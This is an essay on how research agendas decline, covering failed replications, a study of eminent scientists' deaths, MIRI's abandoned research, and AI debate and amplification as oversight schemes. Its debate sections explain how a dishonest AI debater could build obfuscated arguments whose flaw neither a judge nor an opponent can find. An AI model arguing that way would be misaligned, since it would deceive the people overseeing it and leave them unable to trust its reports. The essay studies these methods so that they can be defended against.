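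By Meehl's rule, psychologists had little reason to defend ego depletion in 2016, because most of its successes had predicted only the direction of an effect. According to Mastroianni, they have kept publishing new studies of it anyway. He also counted more than a thousand papers on growth mindset, another disputed idea, in the first three months of 2026. That total doesn't separate papers that test the idea from papers that only mention it.

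Studies of citations show more clearly how researchers respond. Tom Hardwicke and colleagues (2021) looked at four cases in psychology in which a replication in many laboratories had strongly contradicted a well-known finding. Afterwards, favourable citations of the original work fell only slightly and unfavourable ones rose slightly. Many papers that cited the original did not mention the replication at all. Among those that cited both and still favoured the original, about half gave a reason. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) covered more findings, from psychology, economics and general science journals. When later papers cited a finding that had failed to replicate, only 12 per cent of them acknowledged the failure.

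A scientist who disagrees with a replication and explains why may be doing what Duhem's argument allows. Not mentioning the replication is harder to excuse, because a scientist who didn't know about it, or knew and left it out, carried on without weighing the evidence.

### Perpetual dispute as a verdict

Mastroianni thinks that more replications will not help. Nobody can show that an effect does not exist, because that would require proving that no experiment could ever produce it. Declaring an effect "not real" also gives its supporters a reason to continue, because any small positive result then becomes news. He proposes that scientists stop arguing about whether such theories are dead and call them embarrassing instead. If people have studied an effect for decades and well-informed colleagues still doubt that it exists, researchers should take the dispute as a sign that they should study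 something else.

This rule is about which ideas to pursue, and it gives a sensible answer for ego depletion. A real effect of 0.06 would be almost as good a reason to work on something else as no effect at all. Mastroianni knows that sound ideas can be embarrassing too, and mentions continental drift and the germ theory of disease. He argues that a young idea may be both embarrassing and promising, but an old one that is still embarrassing probably has no merit. Continental drift fits this argument poorly, because Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912 and most geologists did not accept that continents move until the 1960s.

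The rule also doesn't identify which side of a dispute should give up. Mastroianni describes how Camillo Golgi used his 1906 Nobel Prize speech to attack the theory that the brain is made of separate cells. Santiago Ramón y Cajal, the theory's main champion, shared the prize and was in the audience. A rule against long disputes would have counted against Ramón y Cajal, who was right, as much as against Golgi. Ego depletion is an easier case because the alternative view is that the effect is small or absent, and nobody needs to build a research career on that view.

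Under the rule, every agenda in a pre-paradigmatic field would count as a failure. The schools of optics before Newton disputed one another's theories for generations, and members of each could have called the others an embarrassment. Long dispute is a bad sign when both sides accept the same test and the results keep coming out near zero, but when the schools do not agree on a test, it shows only that the field is young.

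### When a leading scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) uses scientists' deaths to study how much the direction of research depends on individuals. Unlike a failed replication, a colleague's death gives scientists no evidence against an agenda, so if they leave it anyway, something other than evidence was keeping them there. The title refers to Max Planck, who wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die.

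"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. To find the subfields each had worked in, the study took the papers from the scientist's last five years that listed him or her as last author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory. A PubMed tool then used keywords, titles and abstracts to find articles on similar subjects. Each paper and its related articles made up one small subfield, for a total of 3,076. The tool ignores citations and co-authorship, so it does not favour the scientist's friends.

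For comparison, Azoulay and his co-authors chose papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. Each came from the same journal and year as a deceased scientist's paper, and had a similar number of authors and citations and a last author of about the same age. One of the ten matches for a 1998 paper on yeast by Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, was a paper on hepatitis C by Alan Perelson. The matching produced 31,142 control subfields. Publication in the two groups followed similar paths until the deaths and then diverged, which is good evidence that the deaths caused the difference.

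After a death, the number of articles by the scientist's former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the controls, and the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Former co-authors wrote only about 11 per cent of the articles to begin with. In a subfield with 100 articles, theirs would fall from 11 to about 9, while the others would rise from 89 to about 97. Overall output grew by roughly 5 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

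Most of the new authors had published little or nothing in the subfield. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, and the growth came mainly from articles that did not cite the dead scientist. The number of articles by non-collaborators that ended up among the most cited 1 per cent in biomedicine rose by about 38 per cent, while the number of little-cited articles hardly changed.

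Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the eminent scientists had been blocking their rivals. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and another three had been journal editors. More probably, outsiders did not want to compete with a famous figure. Non-collaborators' output rose by about 13 per cent after the death of a highly cited scientist, but by less than 4 per cent after the death of a less cited one.

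The scientists' collaborators may have done more to keep outsiders out. In the most eminent scientists' subfields, outsiders' output rose by about 14 per cent where few of the collaborators had served on grant panels, and did not rise where more of them had. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the comparisons are correlational and several of the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

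The study suggests that some subfields had kept to one approach for too long. Growth was greatest where the scientist's work had been losing momentum before the death. But the newcomers published no more in total than before, so they must have done less in the subfields they came from, and nobody knows what those subfields lost. High citation counts show that other scientists used the new work, but not that it was a better use of everyone's time. Azoulay and colleagues call the effect on welfare ambiguous and add that gatekeeping might help a new field by letting people build on shared assumptions.

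They also chose biomedicine partly because it is a large field with a settled framework, where an outsider can recognize good work. A small field without a paradigm may have no outsiders ready to step in, so the loss of a leader could end an agenda altogether. Rosenblatt's death nearly ended one line of work on neural networks.

### Do older scientists resist new theories?

Direct tests of Planck's remark, which is about belief, have given it little support. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond (1978) studied how British scientists responded to Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). The small minority who still rejected evolution after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than those who had accepted it. But among those who had accepted it by 1869, older scientists had taken no longer to do so than younger ones. Peter Messeri (1988) found that older geologists accepted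 plate tectonics sooner than their younger colleagues, perhaps because a secure reputation made it less risky for them to back a controversial theory.

These findings are compatible with what happens after a leading scientist's death, because an older biologist can accept a new idea and still carry on with the old experiments. Age seems to affect what people work on. Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen traced when new terms first appeared in biomedical papers, and The EDU Ledger's *Less Established Researchers More Prone to Try Out New Ideas* reports that they found early-career scientists more likely to try out newer ideas. Mastroianni similarly says that science advances by young people's decisions about what to study. If so, an agenda can stop attracting young scientists long before its senior members change their minds.

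### Counting topics as they decline

Large databases now let researchers follow whole topics instead of chosen cases. *The zbMATH Open Knowledge Graph* (2026) describes a database covering centuries of mathematical publications, and charts the number of papers on probability and on logic by decade. It offers the charts only as a starting point for historians looking for ideas that declined and came back. That caution is justified, because the number of papers on a topic can fall whether mathematicians have solved its problems, given up on them or renamed them.

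Researchers rename ideas often enough that counts of papers can mislead. According to Mastroianni, psychologists no longer write about "power posing", the idea that standing in an expansive posture makes people feel and act more powerful, but they publish similar studies under headings such as "embodiment" and "expansive posture". Counts are more useful for testing an explanation of why an idea declined, as Radomski and colleagues did when they searched the early papers on stomach ulcers.

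*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) follows researchers through the rise of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. It measures how closely people who published at ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, kept to their earlier topics. The later work of those who kept closest had less impact. Their topics might have gone out of fashion, so the study also tracks whether each topic's share of the conference papers was growing. People working on growing topics did have more impact.

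A citation penalty hurts the scientist, but it is only weak evidence that the field would have gained if more people had switched. The study also has a gap that matters for judging whether people gave up too early. The researchers tried to trace 40 of the authors who had stopped appearing at the two conferences by searching for papers posted online, but about two thirds of the names matched at least three different people, so they could not identify the right one. Someone who left to pursue an unfashionable idea elsewhere therefore looks the same in the data as someone who left research.

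Statistics like these are most useful for identifying researchers who stay with an idea too long. This requires a dated event that should have changed their minds, such as a large failed replication, and a record of what they published next. Even then, someone has to argue that they could have used their time better. Abandoning an idea too early leaves much less to count, because the work that would have shown the mistake was never done. On a chart of papers per year, the vortex atom in the 1890s and neural networks in the early 1970s would both appear as falling lines, and nobody could have predicted from the chart that only neural networks would recover.

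## MIRI's decision to drop its main research in 2020

MIRI's December 2020 announcement gives the reasons for its decision, which a chart showing a decline would not. But MIRI had published almost none of the research it was dropping, so outsiders have very little of the evidence behind its leaders' conclusion.

### What MIRI disclosed about the new directions

MIRI had concentrated on agent foundations since 2013. According to *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018), this work centred on "embedded agency", the problem of describing mathematically a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about. Such a reasoner is smaller than its environment, has no sharp boundary with it, must reason about itself, and may contain parts that work against each other. A chess program avoids these difficulties because it only has to reason about a board.

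In 2017, MIRI started new research directions while continuing its work on agent foundations. The new directions grew out of ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein. The most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network through many small changes that reduce its error. MIRI's leaders expected that very powerful systems trained this way would be too opaque to align. They wanted an equally widely applicable method that produced systems people could understand and direct from the start. Researchers also looked for parts of thinking that a computer could carry out transparently, and experimented with deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into software.

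Much of the daily work was programming, often in Haskell, a language with close ties to mathematical logic. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris described the technical side as thinking about various kinds of mathematics and implementing it. The programming let MIRI use good engineers, whereas its older research had needed a rare type of mathematician. Soares did not expect the new methods to compete with machine learning on speed or efficiency, or to sort pictures of cats any time soon.

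MIRI therefore could not measure its progress by what its programs did. Soares's goal was "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which muddled the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a student today can reason about correctly because later mathematicians worked out the concepts. Soares accepted that, for now, people would have to recognise MIRI's deconfusion mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

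He did mention one definite result. While working on the new directions, he had solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which asks when an agent that can modify itself will preserve properties such as its safety. He also wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". Two years later, he and Yudkowsky had given up on it as their main project.

### The policy of not publishing

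The 2018 update also announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it made an explicit decision to release them. Soares feared that a better understanding of how to align AI might also help people build more powerful AI. He could not tell in advance whether MIRI's insights would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks the error in a calculation without making the calculation any faster, so its inventors could safely publish it. Probability theory cannot classify images by itself, but the people who developed machine learning relied on it heavily.

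He also thought that secrecy would make the research faster. MIRI's researchers, Soares included, had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not checked, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussion private. Secrecy would also save them time explaining half-formed ideas to people who did not share their interests.

Soares also wrote that MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers and raise money, and would get less scientific feedback from people elsewhere. He hoped to limit the harm to recruitment but did not expect to make up for the lost feedback. That loss is especially serious when the goal is deconfusion, because a feeling of understanding is harder for a stranger to check than a proof. A group that feels it understands a subject better may be mistaken, and colleagues who share its intuitions are badly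 placed to notice.

Abram Demski, who worked on MIRI's agent foundations team, came to doubt that secrecy helped. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that secret research is significantly slower because it lacks the feedback loops of public research. He recalled an assumption at MIRI that something would happen if the researchers came up with something good enough, although he never knew what. Neither he nor Soares measured the effect of secrecy, but Demski had worked under the policy for several years, while Soares was predicting what it would do.

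### The announcement

In December 2019 MIRI still felt that it was making steady progress, though its concrete results had been disappointing. A year later MIRI (2020) published Soares's judgment that the project had failed, by which he meant that he and Yudkowsky had lost hope in it. By that definition, only the two of them could say whether it had failed. Other researchers needed to know whether they should lose hope too, and that depended on what had gone wrong.

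Soares's three possible explanations (poor execution, a hard domain and a flawed theory) have different consequences for other researchers. If the only problem was poor execution, a better team might succeed, but if the domain was too hard, that team would probably get stuck too. A flawed theory would be a problem for anyone relying on similar assumptions, even people who had never heard of the project.

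The deadline argument applied whichever explanation was correct. Soares thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon he expected human-level AI and how hard he thought alignment would be. A deadline can justify stopping work on a sound idea, as the model of an agenda with a long period of groundwork showed. But checking such an argument requires a rough date for the deadline and an estimate of the remaining work, and the announcement gave neither.

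The pandemic may have affected the timing. In March 2020 MIRI moved much of its work out of Berkeley, and many researchers spent the year living and working together in quieter places. According to MIRI, this shortened their feedback cycles and led them to do more experiments on the questions most likely to change their minds. The biggest change of direction that followed was the shift away from the 2017 research. If MIRI is right about the effect of the relocation, the researchers' old routine may have delayed what they learned and kept the project going longer than necessary.

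Lack of money did not force MIRI to drop the research. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other donors, for a total of about $6.4 million. MIRI expected to spend roughly $1 million more than that, partly because of the cost of relocating. But it called this strong support, held no formal winter fundraiser and planned to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021.

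MIRI wound the research down gradually. Some staff left because MIRI was moving away from work that suited them. Others switched to different experiments, and a third group tried to rescue the 2017 directions, perhaps by finding mistakes in how MIRI had approached them. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) reports that MIRI supported the programme on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022, but gives no date for the end of that support. MIRI's leaders announced it when they lost hope in the research, but they seem not to have announced when the research ended.

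### How readers confused two agendas

Some readers thought MIRI's 2020 announcement was about agent foundations. One wrote that MIRI was giving up its current approach to the subject, and a MIRI employee replied that the organization was cutting back only the research directions begun in 2017. The reader used "agent foundations" to mean any research into the basis of agency, while the employee meant a particular set of problems MIRI had been working on since 2014.

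MIRI's public statements made it easy to confuse its new research with agent foundations. In 2018 Soares called the new work "quite contiguous" with agent foundations. He also warned that people who were not excited by logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, would probably not like the new research either. Because the new research was private, most people could judge it only by the public work.

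Agent foundations research was productive in 2020. Scott Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a theory in which the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one divides up the situation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on infra-Bayesianism, which describes how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one is considering. MIRI called these two projects its most interesting public work of the year.

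The confusion may have harmed agent foundations. A researcher MIRI used to pay believes that when MIRI declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed. This is one person's impression, but it is plausible. When a group publishes its failed work, readers can see which assumptions the failure affects. If it doesn't, they are likely to assume that whatever else they associate with the group has failed too.

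### From research to policy

MIRI's leaders eventually lost hope in agent foundations too. In January 2024, under a new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It now aimed for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The leaders thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time, and the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for the time until human-level AI was nine years. The public and policymakers had also been more receptive to warnings about extinction than MIRI had expected.

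Unlike in 2020, MIRI now had an alternative it considered better. It thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed in a footnote to the announcement. Thiergart accepted a short-term push on policy but thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the long run, and wanted technical work that could support regulation, such as work on safety standards.

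A reader made the more basic objection that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and many of them started from similar assumptions, so their lack of success was weak evidence that the problem could not be solved in time. The reader compared them to the physicists of the late nineteenth century, who spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to absolute rest. The objection works well against the claim that nobody can solve alignment soon, but less well against MIRI's choice of what to work on, because a few more people with different assumptions might still have had only a very small chance.

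In June 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that its agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown more pessimistic about such work producing significant results in time. MIRI praised the team's research and had considered keeping the team as an independent group under its legal and financial umbrella, but decided against this. In the discussion of the newsletter, a MIRI employee explained that the leaders did not have enough "aggregate hope" in the work to keep supporting it, though the employee thought it was good that the work existed.

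One commenter found the decision odd because, if MIRI succeeded in pausing AI, researchers would need something useful to do with the extra time, and agent foundations was an obvious candidate. Another had drafted an open letter arguing that this kind of research should be ready in case AI systems became able to speed it up. They dropped the letter after talking to the team and deciding that the team would be better off in an organisation that believed in its work.

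No such organisation existed yet. Demski had spent much of the first half of 2024 on the discussions that led to the team's closure and then on looking for money and jobs, and he asked readers to fund him through small monthly donations. A new group, AFFINE, applied for money on behalf of several former members but received little. It later argued that funders prefer work whose results are easy to recognise within months, which steers newcomers towards easier and less important problems. Some of the community stayed together, and in *Announcing*, Iliad invited applications for a third Agent Foundations conference, for about 35 people, in March 2026.

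In 2026, Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni would join Gillen at Resolution, a new nonprofit, to continue in the spirit of MIRI's team. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of Resolution's first grant depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. The grant is for all of Resolution's research, which combines theory with experiments and makes heavy use of AI. Resolution argues that AI systems can now make real progress on theory, and that proofs are a better way to check automated work than most experiments.

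This partly reverses MIRI's argument from the deadline. Faster progress in AI leaves theorists less time, but it may also reduce the time they need. This counterargument was already available in June 2024, as the unsent letter shows, so it is fair to ask whether MIRI gave it enough weight. However, Gillen doubts that the team's work will be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon and, like MIRI, ranks efforts to delay superintelligence above technical research. The two differ mainly over what these particular researchers should do, and mathematicians who are good at theory may contribute little to a policy campaign.

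### The dispute over what agent foundations is worth

Richard Ngo, who had taken up agent foundations about two years earlier, argued in 2026 that it is the only part of alignment that still consistently aims at scientific understanding. By this he means finding new concepts that change how people think about a subject, as Newton and Darwin did. He argues that people who want to influence a superintelligence must predict how their work will hold up in conditions nobody has seen. Good scientific theories have sometimes held far beyond the cases they were based on, while improvements to today's AI systems may stop working when the systems change.

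A well-known result shows what the field produces. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. It looks as though they might wait for each other for ever, but they do not:

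- Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate.
- If C has a proof, each program will find it and cooperate, which makes C true. The programs can therefore prove "if C is provable, then C".
- By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if C is provable, then C" can also prove C.
- So C has a proof, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

An early contributor, whom the paper on this result cites for its main finding, replied to Ngo that agent foundations has little connection to the AI systems people are now building. Today's leading systems are neural networks, which do not generally choose actions by searching for proofs about one another's code. The reply carries particular weight because the contributor has good reason to value the work and loves the subject as mathematics and philosophy. The contributor leaves others to judge whether it deserves funding.

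Soares had said in 2018 that such theories were not supposed to be of practical use yet. A fairer test, which Lakatos applied to Carnap, is whether theorists are removing the simplifications they started with. They have removed at least one. The argument above gives the programs unlimited time to look for proofs, but MIRI reported in 2020 that the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* had published a version by Andrew Critch for programs with limited resources. Nobody has shown how to extend that version to neural networks, which is the step the contributor objected to.

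Another critic told Ngo that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics. Ngo answered that people could have said the same of motion before Newton, or of life before Darwin. He conceded that some fields have not turned out to have such a theory. His examples are successes, like the famous stories of revived ideas, so they do not show how often a messy subject turns out to have a simple theory.

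Wei Dai, whose early work on decision theory Ngo admires, objected to Ngo's trust in the people behind the research. For years MIRI had planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher. Dai thought this showed very poor judgement, and that a larger grant to MIRI in 2016 would have paid for an attempt to carry out the plan. When Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had the plan in 2016, Dai pointed to MIRI's earlier statements, the lack of a clear retraction, and what a former employee had said. Ngo also argued that the plan would have failed safely, because the first step was to solve agent foundations. Dai's objection is a reason not to defer to MIRI on strategy, in 2016 or in 2024, but it doesn't affect whether the theorems are sound.

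The two sides also disagree about what counts as agent foundations. When a defender of other technical work listed promising research, including a theory of agents that uses causal diagrams, Ngo counted some of it as agent foundations. A MIRI employee made a similar claim in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, calling the old team a "slam dunk" whose ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. If supporters may claim any successful theory of agents for the field, the field can hardly fail. Supporters could address this worry by naming the ideas that later researchers took from agent foundations and would probably not have found without it.

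### Learning from an unpublished failure

Critics can argue about agent foundations because they can read it. For the 2017 programme, they have only a few general descriptions and MIRI's admission that it failed. The admission is credible because MIRI depended on donations and could easily have used its secrecy to hide the problem. MIRI was also more open about its failure than Kelvin, who explained in a footnote, years later, why he had given up the vortex atom.

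Such an admission should change people's minds more if the attempt was thorough. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the approach is workable and a one in three chance that MIRI's attempt was thorough. Suppose also that a thorough attempt at a workable approach would fail 20 per cent of the time and a poor one 95 per cent, while an unworkable approach always fails. By Bayes's rule, news of the failure lowers the chance that the approach is workable only from 20 to about 15 per cent. A record showing that the attempt was thorough would lower it to about 5 per cent, and one showing that it was poor would leave it at about 19. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much more an outsider can learn from a failure when there is a record of how thorough the attempt was.

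The leaders' confidence cannot replace those details. In 2018 they had seen all the private work and did not expect it to fail soon, which was a poor forecast. Their pessimism in 2020 deserves more trust because it drew on two more years of evidence, but it still came from the same few people, judging without outside criticism.

People could judge, without seeing any of the research, whether AI developers were likely to adopt a safer alternative to gradient descent if MIRI found one. The plan depended on developers doing so, and Soares did not expect the alternative to match existing methods for speed or ease of use. That was a good reason in 2017 to doubt that the programme would affect the first very powerful systems, and the continued success of gradient descent has made the reason stronger.

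MIRI still had a reason for secrecy after the project failed, because some staff hoped to rescue the theory, and a theory that might work might also be dangerous. That reason weakens as the hope fades. MIRI could also have said more about the three explanations without describing its methods, for example by reporting whether the rescue attempts had found mistakes in the execution. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI quoted Soares's verdict on the project but did not say which explanation was right.

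## Amplification and debate after a theoretical obstacle

MIRI said almost nothing about what had gone wrong with its 2017 research. In December 2020, the month of MIRI's announcement, two researchers described an obstacle to their own agenda in enough detail for others to work on it. Their argument helped to slow the agenda, though they had no theorem against it and no decisive experiment.

### Splitting questions that are too hard to judge

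Developers train AI systems partly on people's ratings of their answers, which works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. For harder questions, Paul Christiano proposed iterated amplification, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as building a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier subquestions. Beth Barnes, who worked on these ideas at OpenAI, explained the procedure on the podcast AXRP (2021). A model first learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then takes on a larger problem, hands parts of it to the model and combines the answers. A second model learns to imitate this team, and the person can hand it parts of a still larger problem. If every question splits into three, ten rounds produce a model that imitates a tree with 59,049 helpers on its lowest level, although no team of that size is ever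 assembled.

Amplification depends on factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can solve hard problems by splitting them into pieces, each of which someone can handle while knowing very little about the rest.

Debate relies on a similar assumption. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other. The systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Because one system can win only if the other loses, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

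Suppose a judge must determine the total of a ledger with 1,024 entries but has no time to read it. One debater, Alice, says 50,000, but the true total is 49,000. The judge asks Alice for the totals of the two halves. These must add up to 50,000, so at least one is wrong. The other debater, Bob, has added up the ledger and can identify a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds one entry is left. The judge looks it up and finds that Alice misstated it, so exposing her error took ten small sums and one lookup.

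Irving and colleagues proved that in a mathematical version of the game, a judge with limited time can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE, which includes finding perfect play in many board games. But their proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Bob can find the wrong half of a ledger just by adding, but on other questions an honest debater may be unable to find the mistake.

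### Ought's experiments with film reviews

The nonprofit Ought tested factored cognition on people, without any machine learning. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) described an experiment with Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations that counted against the claim. Each judge then saw a single step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. Ought counted an argument as valid only if every step passed.

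Ought analysed 49 arguments, 25 of them for false claims. Judges who saw only the claim were guessing. When judges assessed arguments with subclaims, the method classified 69 per cent of the claims correctly, whereas calling every claim false would have been right 51 per cent of the time. But Ought chose the best way of combining the judgements after seeing the results, and other reasonable choices gave 55 or 59 per cent. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought called the method "brittle".

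Judges also found it hard to notice when an argument left something out. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world. The subclaims were that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. These were true, but the reviewer was excited because of the film's artistic treatment of history, and no subclaim linked the excitement to the politics. The opposing expert could not point out this gap because they could only quote the review.

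Ought proposed to let opponents explain their objections and to build larger trees of subclaims. It hoped to show that deeper trees give more accurate results, with five levels doing much better than two. But Ought later wrote that it had ended these experiments at the end of 2019, before the report came out. Lack of money does not seem to have been the reason, since Ought announced $3.8 million in donations soon afterwards. It then built Elicit, at first for forecasters and later as a research assistant that finds and summarises academic papers.

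Ought's stated reasons were mostly about the new work. It argued that building products and testing ideas was one of the best ways to make AI safer, and that developers should supervise an AI system's reasoning process instead of only its results. Elicit applied factored cognition by breaking research tasks into steps, and Ought published a software library for doing this with language models. Ought later spun Elicit off as a company with $9 million in venture funding.

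This is a clear case of absorption, because the idea survived in a product while the experiments ended. But the product's usefulness as a research assistant is not evidence of whether judges who each see one step of an argument can catch a deliberately misleading one. The 49 short arguments were too few to settle that question.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

Barnes ran debates between people at OpenAI on physics questions whose answers the judges did not know. The team found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and fixed most of them. For example, a debater could say something ambiguous and later claim whichever meaning was convenient. To fix this, the team let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to the ambiguous statement, so that inconsistent answers would show.

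Researchers working on debate had no fix for what Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater gives a long argument for a conclusion that both debaters know is false, but neither can find the mistake in the argument. Suppose Alice claims that a certain 617-digit number is prime. She splits this into two claims, that it has no prime factors below some number X and none between X and the number itself. A quick test shows Bob that the number is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. He knows that one of Alice's two claims is false but cannot say which.

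Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument, because factoring is known to be hard. They also gave a recipe in formal logic that works for any false claim X. The dishonest debater picks a statement B that is about as likely to be true as false, and defends X with two claims:

- B implies X.
- If B implies X, then X.

A debater can argue for a statement X by making two claims, "B implies X" and "not-B implies X", which together prove X. If X is true, both claims are true. If X is false, the first claim is false when B is true, and the second is false when B is false, so someone who does not know whether B is true cannot tell which claim is false. The debater can then defend each claim in the same way with a new statement. However often this is repeated, if X is false, exactly one of the final claims is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024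 claims, and a judge who checks 100 of them at random has about a 10 per cent chance of finding the false one.

The judge cannot reject arguments just for being long, because honest debaters need long arguments too. Barnes and Christiano's honest arguments about physics had around thirty steps before they were half finished, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step. If the judge has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right about each step of a sixty-step argument, the chance of being right about all of them is only about 55 per cent.

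They concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if it was small enough for somebody to find any flaw, or "robust enough" to be correct unless it contained many flaws. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified with either kind of argument.

The evidence for this was a set of examples and a general argument. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. But when a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was "not systematically", and nobody had measured how often such arguments worked. Irving and others had raised the theoretical problem several years earlier, and the new finding was that people could exploit it in ordinary language. This still put the burden of proof on supporters of debate, because the logical method for constructing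 these arguments is general and nobody could say how a judge should recognise them.

### Who stopped and who carried on

Barnes and Christiano wrote that machine learning experiments or theory would probably be a better way to investigate the problem than more debates between people, but they did not say that debate had failed. They had also begun to think about how to trust what a model has learned from data. Experts often know things from long experience that they cannot support with an argument a layperson could check, and debate does little to help with such knowledge.

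Amplification faded with less explanation. The same obstacle applies to it, because a tree of subquestions may include some that the model cannot answer, and nobody can tell a good tree from a bad one without unpacking the whole tree. In the discussion of the update, the team promised a separate post about this. A reader later could not find the post and asked whether the obstacle was the main reason interest in amplification had fallen so far.

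Richard Ngo suggests another reason in *What just happened?*. He recalls that amplification was by far the most discussed proposal of its kind around 2018, but says that Christiano, Irving and others immediately put their effort into the engineering needed to train language models on human feedback instead. If so, the agenda was already short of people when Barnes and Christiano published the obstacle. Ngo joined OpenAI only in 2021, so his account is partly second-hand, but it is compatible with the other explanation, because one unsolved problem can easily stall an agenda that few people are working on.

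Irving kept working on debate, later at Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, and other people took it up too. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes research based on the 2018 proposal and on a newer agenda from New York University and Anthropic. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman called that agenda a "fork" of the older ideas. When somebody asked whether anyone was still interested in factored cognition, Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, named Bowman among others.

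### New rules for the game

In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater with limited computing power can always win. The debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, so an opponent never has to guess which branch contains the mistake. A reader had suggested much the same to Barnes and Christiano in 2020. The reply was that it would work, and was close to how people would probably run debates in practice, but that it gave up on settling questions whose full arguments are too long to write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this matters because an AI system may reach an answer in a few steps of its own, while the version a person can follow is too long for the system to produce.

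Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues returned to splitting questions in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice again divides a claim into subclaims, but Bob now only has to estimate how likely each is to be true, not find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and she earns points only if she is right. Suppose that one of 100 subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. If Bob gives each a 99 per cent chance of being true, Alice can expect to gain almost nothing whichever one she picks, because her obfuscation also keeps her from knowing which subclaim is false.

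But Bob can treat an honest argument the same way. If a true conclusion needs all 100 subclaims, he can say that one of them is certainly false and that each has a 1 per cent chance of being the false one. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion but only slightly wrong about each subclaim. The protocol cannot distinguish the honest argument from the dishonest one, so it rejects both.

For this reason, an honest Alice can be sure of winning only with stable arguments. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. An argument that needs all of its 100 subclaims to be right has ρ = 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two thirds of the studies did, a quarter of those favourable studies would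 have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is only 4.

The guarantee also covers only the average question, so Bob may still lose on some. The computation he needs grows as 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims. For ten subclaims that is a factor of about a billion, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error.

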